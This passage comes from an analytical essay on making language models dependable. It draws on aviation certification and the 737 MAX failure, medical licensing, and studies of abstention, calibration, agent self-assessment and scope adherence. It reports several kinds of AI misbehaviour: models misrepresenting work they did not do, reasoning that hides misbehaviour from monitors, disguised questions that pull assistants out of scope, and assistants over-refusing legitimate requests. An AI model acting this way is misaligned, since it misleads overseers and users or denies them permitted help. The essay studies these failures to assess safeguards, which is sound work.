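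The US National Transportation Safety Board took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. The pilots reversed the movement with switches on the control wheel, but it began again about five seconds later. Later in the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

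The pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing's managers approved a redesign of MCAS on 30 March 2016. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all references to it from the manual, and the FAA agreed.

MCAS had no alert of its own either. Boeing considered a warning light in 2012 but dropped the idea. Its chief engineer for commercial aircraft later testified that an existing light covered the function. The proposed light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, but in the crashes MCAS did activate. Boeing intended another alert, which told pilots when the two sensors disagreed, to be standard equipment, but it worked only if the airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge. The committee found that this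 alert did not work on about 80% of the fleet, according to Business Jet Traveler.

### Foreseen, but not fully analysed

Critics of the autopilot standard can say that certified systems give alerts only for failures their designers foresaw. The 737 MAX supports a slightly different claim, because people at Boeing foresaw the failure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documents that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. Engineers questioned the reliance on one sensor in 2015, and in 2016 they asked what false readings would do and whether pilots could counter repeated activations. Democratic staff wrote the report, but these findings come from Boeing's emails and engineering documents.

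Boeing included an unwanted MCAS activation in its safety assessment. To test it, engineers moved the stabilizer in a simulator and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots didn't get the other alerts that reading would trigger. Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", partly on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and act at once.

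On the real flights, the false reading also activated alerts for disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. None of these warnings indicated that an automatic function was moving the stabilizer. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions didn't adequately account for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots, and it compared the confusion to that on Air France 447.

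The case shows that a certificate does not guarantee a clear alert, even for a failure the manufacturer's own engineers have raised. But it is a poor argument for being more lenient with language models. An assessor could have described the problem in one line, as a false high reading from one of two sensors. The developer of a language model has no similar list of faults to check. If aviation's process can miss a failure that is this easy to describe, developers should be less confident of finding failures that are harder to describe.

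### What changed after the crashes

Defenders of the aviation standard reply that the system learns from its accidents. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. In its summary of the review, the FAA (2020) describes these changes, among others:

| Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | It compares both, and a difference of more than 5.5 degrees prevents it from using the reading |
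| It could activate again after each correction by the pilots | It activates once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack |
| Repeated commands could overpower the control column | A limit leaves pilots enough control through the column alone |
| The sensor alert required an optional gauge | The alert works on every aircraft |
| Some rare computer failures required a fast response from the pilots | A monitor detects and stops wrong stabilizer commands |

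Most of these are engineering controls, the third level of the hierarchy, although Boeing also revised the procedures and pilot training. The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

The first response, nine days after the Lion Air crash, had been weaker. The FAA ordered airlines to add details of the symptoms to the manual and told pilots to follow an existing procedure, which included switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. Four months later, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same failure. The flight data suggest that they switched off the motor, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently on again. MCAS activated once more,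 and the nose dropped. The instructions had not prevented a second crash, which supports the case for barriers that don't depend on a person's response.

Manufacturers were still using the same assessment process for new designs, so the NTSB also recommended that they consider every alert a failure might trigger before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the crew.

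Aviation did correct itself, but only after a second crash, and it had flight recorders to reveal the common cause and an authority that could ground the fleet. When a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, there may be no investigation, and the user may never learn that the advice was wrong. The FAA's new requirement covers only "foreseeable" failures, so the critics are still partly right about foresight.

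### A licence to practise

An autopilot controls a few quantities, such as altitude and heading, and engineers can specify acceptable values for each. A language model's work is more like a doctor's. Patients describe their problems in their own words, two competent doctors may disagree, and nobody can list every possible mistake in advance. Medical boards therefore license the person instead of certifying every decision. A doctor passes examinations, works under supervision and then practises within a defined scope. A board can restrict or withdraw the licence.

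In *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel argue that medical generative AI doesn't fit the US framework for medical devices, which regulators designed for products with more specific uses. They propose regulating it more like a clinician, with tests of competence, human supervision and continued checks on the quality of its work.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the US Congress, would go further in one respect, by allowing an AI system to qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the Food and Drug Administration has approved, cleared or authorised the product. The bill doesn't by itself create equivalents for AI of the examinations and supervised training that doctors go through.

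A scope of practice also resembles an operational design domain, but it relies on professional judgment in borderline cases. A nurse who is unsure whether a task is within that scope can ask a doctor. A hospital could similarly require a model to refer any suspected heart attack to a physician. But the model would still have to recognise the signs of one, so a licence would not solve the problem of detection.

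Exams are also weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person. A medical exam covers a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and the board assumes that someone who can answer difficult questions about the heart can also handle the routine ones. That is reasonable for people, who learn the basics first and share broadly similar abilities. It is less reasonable for a model with uneven abilities, which may answer hard questions and fail easy ones. The model may also have seen the exam questions, or very similar ones, in its training text, in which case a pass is weaker evidence that it can treat patients.

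Supervised practice is better evidence because the cases come from the job itself. But it takes many cases to find rare errors. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 1,000, and a doctor carefully checks 500 independent cases. The probability that the doctor sees no such mistake is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61,

so the model would probably finish its supervised period with a clean record. A hospital could test it on thousands of past cases much faster than it could test a trainee. However, old records don't show what a patient would have said if the model had asked a different question.

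A licence also applies to one person, whereas a developer can deploy the same model in a thousand hospitals. A doctor's mistaken belief about a drug affects that doctor's patients, while the same error in the model could affect patients in all those hospitals at once. The developer may also replace the model after it has passed, which would be like sending a different doctor to work under the same licence. A sensible scheme would therefore license a particular version and require new tests after significant changes, which would make it resemble certification.

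### Pilot and co-pilot

In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz take a different lesson from aviation and suggest treating AI as a co-pilot that works under a person's direction. The person makes the critical decisions, chooses which tasks to hand over and can take them back. The AI contributes particular skills and acts as a backup, but its role must be well defined.

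Sellen and Horvitz base this advice on research into automation, starting with a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. People find it hard to watch for rare events. In a classic experiment, even highly motivated participants struggled to stay attentive for more than about half an hour. Someone who has only been watching may also not know enough about the situation to take over. Sellen and Horvitz cite China Airlines flight 006, which fell about 30,000 feet in 1985 after an engine failed and the pilot, who was relying on the autopilot, became disoriented. Over time, automation can also erode the skills people need when it fails. People may also trust it too much, accepting its output without question or waiting for an alert before they act.

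A company that makes employees review AI output all day therefore gives them a job people do badly. Sellen and Horvitz recommend keeping people actively involved and considering whether the AI should check the person's work instead, as a spelling checker does. In aircraft maintenance, for example, the mechanic could look up the torque and enter it, and the assistant could warn the mechanic if the value seemed wrong for that aircraft. If the assistant missed an error, the mechanic would still have done the lookup. This advantage would shrink if the mechanic became careless because the assistant usually caught mistakes.

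The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to stop it, and they landed safely. A person who isn't flying can evidently be a useful monitor during an obvious emergency, but such an emergency is easier to notice than one wrong AI answer among hundreds of good ones.

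The co-pilot comparison also has a weakness, because a human co-pilot is a qualified pilot who can explain a concern and, if necessary, fly the aircraft. Sellen and Horvitz do not assume that a model is equally dependable, and they want it to have well-calibrated confidence in its output and to show users when it is uncertain. Making the human the pilot and the model the co-pilot therefore still requires the uncertainty signals that better training is meant to provide.

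The published version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* also concedes that human oversight doesn't always improve results, and that machines can be more accurate than people at some predictions and diagnoses. It still favors leaving a person in charge, partly because someone has to be accountable for the decision. That is a sound reason for a hospital to name a responsible doctor, but it doesn't show that the doctor will catch the model's errors.

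The arrangement also requires a user who can do the pilot's job. A mechanic can check a torque value against the manual, and a doctor can question a diagnosis. Someone without medical training who asks a chatbot about chest pain is not equipped to catch a wrong answer, and no expert is there to catch it for them.

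## Whether uncertainty signals hold up on hard and unfamiliar tasks

A person who can't judge an answer has to rely on the model's own warning. For that warning to work, the model must contain information about which of its answers are wrong and state it in the output, and that information must stay reliable when the task changes. Discussions often merge these three claims, although the evidence for each differs. On short factual questions, models clearly contain such information, since semantic entropy and P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. However, models state this information inconsistently, and it becomes less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. For agents that work through many steps, it can be almost useless.

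### Questions that have no answer

A dog owner writes that the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't mentioned, so a reliable model would ask for it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that, like this one, have no definite answer as written. Some lack a necessary fact or don't make clear what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The researchers made unanswerable versions of standard mathematics and science problems by deleting everything before the final question.

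A response counted as an abstention if it expressed ignorance or uncertainty, or pointed out what the question left open. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. A small language model marked the responses, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had also marked.

The 20 models in the test date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Abstention ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on MediQ, a medical question set. Size hardly mattered; Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

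Training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. Abstention dropped even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most, and the models often invented facts missing from the questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

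Both versions in each pair have the same underlying model, so the extra training is the likely cause. Marking errors matter less for this comparison than for the absolute scores, because the same program marked both versions.

The reasoning text contained more doubt than the answers did. A model could write that something was missing, continue reasoning and then give a definite result. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. This is the clearest evidence that a model can contain a signal of uncertainty that its answer omits. However, written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so a developer can't copy the doubt into the output and treat it as a calibrated alert.

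A standing instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many more unnecessary abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the instruction fixes the underlying problem. It also requires the developer to anticipate which kinds of question will cause trouble, much as an operational design domain does.

There are signs of progress since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September flagship model, describes a task that requires a web search, but the search tool isn't working. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and had a monitoring model read the reasoning. The monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, and concealed uncertainty was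 among the categories that became less common.

OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehavior when it occurs. If the reasoning is also less likely to reveal uncertainty, a monitor that searches it for expressions of doubt will miss more cases where the model is unsure.

### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues wanted developers to lose points for wrong answers, and one widely used benchmark now works that way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test factual recall in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs one, and an abstention earns nothing. This is the rule for a confidence threshold of 50%. A second figure shows what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer:

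hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

At the launch in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% of the questions right, but Grok 4's hallucination rate was 64% and GPT-5's was 81%. That is about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and 49 for GPT-5. An ordinary accuracy ranking would not show this difference in how often the models guessed.

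Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the new ranking with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The table shows that two of these models got their points in different ways. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates and scores, and one column adds up to 101 because of rounding. The last row applies the penalty for a threshold of 75%.

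| Per 100 questions | Grok 4 (2025 version) | GPT-5 (2025 version) | Claude Fable 5.1 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon (v1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 39 | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 39 | 49 | 22 | 5 |
| Partly right or no answer | 22 | 12 | 10 | 37 |
| Net score | 0 | −10 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a 3-point penalty | −78 | −109 | 2 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list, but about a quarter of its definite answers were wrong, compared with about 7% for Carbon. Carbon is much safer for someone who can't check the answers, though someone who checks every answer may prefer Fable 5.1 for its higher accuracy.

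Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 points out of 100, and about 37 of the 46 points it missed were for questions it didn't answer or only partly answered. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) interprets the score as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable at recalling facts. That is true of their knowledge, but it understates how much they have improved at abstaining.

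Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4% against Carbon's 11%, although the article's headline also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. But Argon was not among the top three by net score. With so few wrong answers, it could have ranked below third only by getting fewer than half the questions right, so it must have left about half without a full answer.

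In April, the lowest hallucination rate on the older version was 17%, according to Artificial Analysis. Some of the improvement since then may come from the new selection of questions. Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation, because the 86 models tested when v1.1 launched scored almost the same on the public and private questions. The ranking won't last long. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new flagship models within ten days in November.

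These results show that a current model can decline to answer often enough to avoid most wrong answers on factual questions, but not that it can estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The benchmark records only whether the model answered, so a model could do well at a 50% threshold and still be unable to apply a 95% threshold for a user who needs more certainty.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

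Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and models must state their confidence in each answer. When it launched in January 2025, the leading models got fewer than one in ten questions right but were nearly always confident, with calibration errors above 70%.

The creators chose the questions partly because leading models failed them. Choosing them this way makes overconfidence look worse than it would on an ordinary mix of questions, because it removes many cases in which the models were confident and right. But the result is still relevant, because people most need a warning on questions that are harder than they look.

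Later scores are hard to interpret because a model's calibration error can shrink without any improvement in its judgment. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If it gets 10% of the exam right, its calibration error is 80 percentage points. TecAdmin reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 90% confidence would have an error of only about 16 points, but its confidence still wouldn't help identify the wrong answers. Anyone who publishes a calibration error should therefore publish an AUROC too.

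### Why accuracy can rise without calibration

The usual reward for reasoning models ignores confidence, so it doesn't train them to be better calibrated, and their calibration can get worse.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each. On every question it gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.6 and the other answer 0.4. The favourite is right on 60 questions and the other answer on the remaining 40, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If the program draws its answers at random from these probabilities, the expected share of correct answers is

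0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

If the model always gave its most probable answer, it would be right 60% of the time. Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes that answer's probability towards 1. Accuracy rises by 8 percentage points to 60%, but the model's confidence rises to almost 100%.

On easier questions, the model's favourite answer might have a probability of 0.9 before this training and be right nine times in ten. Training pushes these probabilities towards 1 as well, which makes the easier and harder questions more difficult to tell apart. Raising the temperature, which repaired the calibration of Anthropic's models in 2022, works only if some difference between the two groups remains.

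Researchers have measured this pattern in real models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that Qwen3-8B reasoned better after training with the conventional reward, but its average confidence also rose. Its calibration error on problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics contest increased from 0.312 to 0.362. The change is modest and the problem set is small, but the AbstentionBench results are consistent with it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from example answers and from people's preferences between answers, but it fell after the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct results.

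Developers do not have to accept this tradeoff. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a training method that prevented the loss of calibration in two mathematics models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, while matching or exceeding the accuracy of the standard method. The method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* gives extra weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes, and it improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming. Both results support the view that the reward causes the loss of calibration. But they come from subjects where a program can check the answers, and developers have no such check for much of what people ask a chatbot.

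### A new subject or a new version of the model

Some uncertainty signals hold up better than others when the subject changes. The model that Damani and colleagues trained was much less well calibrated outside its training material, but its AUROC barely changed. Kadavath and colleagues had seen something similar with P(IK). In both cases, the model's confidence scores still ranked answers by how doubtful they were, to a limited extent, but no longer showed how doubtful each one was.

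Even if the ranking holds up, a developer has to set a new alert threshold for each new subject using questions with known answers, and no such questions exist for a subject that nobody anticipated.

The ranking may also fail if the new questions are difficult in a different way. A model that gives inconsistent answers about obscure birthdays may answer consistently, and wrongly, when a medical question leaves out the patient's age. Results on AbstentionBench differ between groups of questions, which shows that a single test can mislead. A developer who checked only the questions with unknown answers would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

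Replacing the model can also invalidate a measurement, even if the subject stays the same. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna in the free version of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026) reports that the updated model made more factual errors than before on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than the August model. Its answers to a set of health questions became about 12% shorter, and its score on the harder health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8.

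If a company had measured Luna's error rate in early October, its figure would have been out of date three weeks later, even though the model's name hadn't changed. OpenAI disclosed the update in an appendix to the model's safety report. The update was meant to change the model's tone, but factual errors also increased, so developers can't assume that an update made for another purpose leaves reliability unchanged.

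### Long answers

Most of these tests concern one short answer, while a page of medical advice may contain 20 separate claims. If each is right with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the chance that the whole page is free of errors is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

About one page in three then contains at least one mistake. A single confidence figure for the page would be of little use, because the reader would still have to find the mistake.

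Alerts for individual claims solve that problem but can raise many false alarms. Suppose one of the 20 claims is false, and a detector catches 80% of false claims while wrongly flagging 10% of true ones. A page then has on average 0.8 correct alerts and 1.9 false ones, so about 70% of alerts flag true claims. A detector that seems good enough on single questions can therefore raise so many false alarms in long answers that readers ignore it. Farquhar and colleagues showed on biographies that semantic entropy can work on individual claims, but their sample was small and the model they tested is now old.

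Companies test long answers mainly by counting errors. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported a factual mistake by an earlier model, and measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially when it had little time to reason.

The choice of conversations may exaggerate Astra's improvement over earlier models. The conversations come from those models' failures, so a new model with the same overall error rate but different weak points would also look better on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. Neither measure shows whether Astra marked its doubtful claims.

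Anthropic includes calibration in its definition of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Mythos Preview scored better than any other Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. Anthropic made these measurements itself, so they carry less weight than those of Artificial Analysis.

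### Agents that judge their own work

An agent that writes software may edit several files and run dozens of commands before it reports that it has finished. The user then has to decide whether to accept the result. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can help with that decision. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of realistic programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model did each task, then another copy inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct. The second copy could read the files but not run the tests.

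| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All three models were far too confident. Across all the methods in the study, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher. The more serious problem is that the AUROC scores were close to 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Sending the results with the lowest estimates to a human reviewer would have worked little better than picking results at random.

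Estimates made before the work, from the task description and existing code alone, separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, but with only 100 tasks the differences are not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's score on this measure before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible solution raises the reviewing model's confidence. In one example, the model gave a task a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy solution, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

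Estimates made during the work were no better as warnings. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, but it fell slightly more on successful runs than on failed ones. A supervisor who stopped every run in which confidence dropped would have stopped runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at roughly twice the cost per task. In one case, a small correction to a library website failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being right, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new information.

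For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug-hunting instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions by almost the same amount. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.01. But because this correction lowers high estimates without changing their order, it does not change the AUROC. For Claude and Gemini, the instruction lowered confidence more on the failed tasks, which suggests that it added real information, although that difference was not significant either.

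Asking several models for a second opinion worked badly. In 87% of cases, all three agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Such shared errors are a common-mode failure, which makes one language model a poor check on another. When the reviewing models had to look for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

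At least some of these models' successors report their work more honestly. In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke false reports, such as claims to have run a check that never took place, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. But an agent can truthfully report that it ran every test and still be wrong that the problem is solved.

Training can improve an agent's forecasts of its own success, as it did for short answers. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B to predict at each step whether its current attempt would succeed. The tasks came from three simulated environments, including text-based household chores and an online shop. On recorded attempts, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In a separate experiment with a live agent doing the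 household chores, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

Hathidara then examined where the improvement came from and found that the trained agent recognised from its first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish between attempts at the same task that were going well and those that were going wrong, although it showed some early signs of this ability in one environment. A company could use such a signal to decide which jobs to give to the agent and which to a person. The signal would be less useful for interrupting a job that has started to go wrong, which is when an autopilot has to alert the crew.

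## Whether models keep to a stated scope

An out-of-scope request is any request outside the task a developer gave the model, whether or not it is harmful. A maintenance assistant that answers a question about tax law has left its operating envelope, even if the answer is right and its stated confidence is accurate.

A model may fail to recognise that a request is out of scope, or it may recognise this and go ahead anyway. Developers can address the first problem with a clearer description of the scope, more information or a better detector. These help little with the second, which requires different training or a barrier outside the model.

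### A chatbot with one job

For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) set up 21 assistants, including ones for a bank, medical appointments and a human resources department. They made each assistant by giving a general model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The prompt was in effect a short operational design domain in plain language. It described the assistant's role, listed what it should and must not do, supplied a standard reply to out-of-scope requests and gave examples of good answers and refusals.

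Each assistant then received three kinds of question, in English, Chinese and Hindi:

- 50 in-scope questions, which ChatGPT wrote and three people checked.
- 3,351 factual exam questions on subjects such as mathematics, which had nothing to do with the assistant's job.
- The same exam questions in disguise. A language model rewrote each one to look like a normal request for that assistant, without changing what it asked. An algebra problem might reappear as a calculation that a clinic supposedly needs before it can book a patient.

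A good assistant accepts the in-scope questions and refuses the rest. The overall score combines the acceptance rate A with the average refusal rate R for plain and disguised questions:

score = 2AR / (A + R).

A model that accepts everything scores zero, and so does one that refuses everything. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain exam questions refused | Disguised exam questions refused | Score |
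|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Two of the leading commercial models of 2025 did well on all three measures. The open models mostly failed on the disguised questions, and Mistral, which scored highest among them, turned away more than a quarter of legitimate customers. Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused disguised questions far more often than plain ones. The prompts also told the assistants to resist manipulation, so it may have been reacting to the disguise rather than the topic.

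Step-by-step reasoning evidently doesn't have one consistent effect on how often models refuse questions. Lei and colleagues conclude that it makes models worse at refusing, especially when the question is disguised, but their figures support only part of this. Across the seven sizes of Qwen-3 that they tested both with and without reasoning, reasoning lowered the average refusal rate in English from 70% to 50% for plain questions but raised it from 17% to 23% for disguised ones (averages calculated from the published scores). In the 30-billion-parameter model, it raised the refusal rate for disguised questions from 24% to 93%.

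Answering one out-of-scope question can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones. In a test of the human resources assistant, the researchers sent a disguised question that the model was known to accept, then asked other out-of-scope questions. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. A refusal rate measured on single questions can therefore greatly overstate how often a model will refuse in a long conversation. To avoid this, a developer could have a separate program judge each request without the earlier messages, although some requests only make sense in context.

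The exam questions are also far outside the assistants' jobs. None resembles the mechanic's request to use a different sealant, which is close to the job but needs an engineer's decision. With a further disguise, Lei and colleagues got even two of the best models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to answer a programming question outside their assigned task. They describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a safe assistant.

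### Two short additions to the prompt

Lei and colleagues tried two fixes, each a sentence or two added after the user's question. In one, they told the model to reduce the question to its simplest form and then respond. In the other, they told it to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and then answer appropriately. Each table cell gives the share of disguised questions refused, then the share of in-scope questions accepted.

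| Model | No addition | Simplify the question | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 4.2% / 99.6% | 37.1% / 91.4% | 85.4% / 98.3% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 24.0% / 84.6% | 73.3% / 88.6% | 96.8% / 86.2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.4% / 99.1% | 74.5% / 98.4% | 73.4% / 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.3% / 96.7% | 70.6% / 81.9% | 93.8% / 56.6% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 18.2% / 73.7% | 19.5% / 92.7% | 69.3% / 37.1% |

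How much each fix helps is a clue to what went wrong. If simplifying a disguised question helps, that suggests the disguise had kept the model from recognizing the question as out of scope. The reminder about the system prompt adds no information about the question, yet it raised Llama-3.3's refusals of out-of-scope questions from 4% to 85%, while the model still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. Llama-3.3 must therefore have been largely able to tell the two apart. This result fits the explanation Lei and colleagues suspect, that the user's text weakens the influence of the earlier instructions because it comes just before the answer. For GPT-5, both fixes helped about equally, so the comparison doesn't favor either cause.

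For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma-3, the reminder mainly made the model refuse more questions of every kind. The effect also depends on the language. With the reminder, Mistral accepted slightly more legitimate questions in English, but in Hindi its acceptance rate fell from 67% to 19%. A developer who tested the reminder only in English would have missed that the Hindi assistant now refused most legitimate questions.

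Both additions are still text that the model processes like any other, so they can make a refusal more likely but cannot enforce one.

### A gate that reads a hidden layer

A developer can also check the request before the model answers. Language models process text through a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use these numbers to decide whether a request belongs to the service. Their method has three steps:

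1. For every layer, a program trains a simple classifier on examples of in-scope and out-of-scope requests.
2. It selects the layer whose classifier best separates the two groups on further examples.
3. It uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that rejects about 5% of in-scope requests at most.

The gate adds only about 1.5% to the time the model needs to process a request, whereas semantic entropy requires ten extra answers. But its guarantee covers only false rejections. How many out-of-scope requests it catches depends on where the boundary runs:

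| In scope | Out of scope | Out-of-scope requests rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Sentences from a translation test | 100% | 1.00 |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 94% | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 40% | 0.75 |
| 38 types of banking request | 39 other types of banking request | 4% | 0.45 |
| Film reviews | More film reviews (a control) | 6% | 0.50 |

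The gate separates travel requests from banking requests well, but it fails to separate in-scope banking requests from out-of-scope ones. It rejected 4% of the out-of-scope banking requests, no more than the share of legitimate requests it is allowed to reject by mistake. In another comparison, using Llama 2, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 on the same collection of banking questions. They don't reconcile the two results, so a developer should not count on the 0.96.

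Li and colleagues also measured how far a request lies from the in-scope examples. This method caught 18% of the out-of-scope banking requests, which is better but still poor. It also rejected every legitimate banking question that a language model had reworded without changing its meaning, whereas the simple classifier rejected 13% of them. A bank that used this method would turn away customers for phrasing an ordinary question in an unfamiliar way.

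Even on an easy boundary, the 5% allowance for wrongly rejected requests matters. Suppose a travel assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are out of scope. At the rate for travel and banking, the gate rejects 188 of these. It may also reject 5% of the 9,800 legitimate requests, or 490, in which case about 72% of all rejected requests would be legitimate. The developer can lower the allowance, but the gate will then catch fewer out-of-scope requests.

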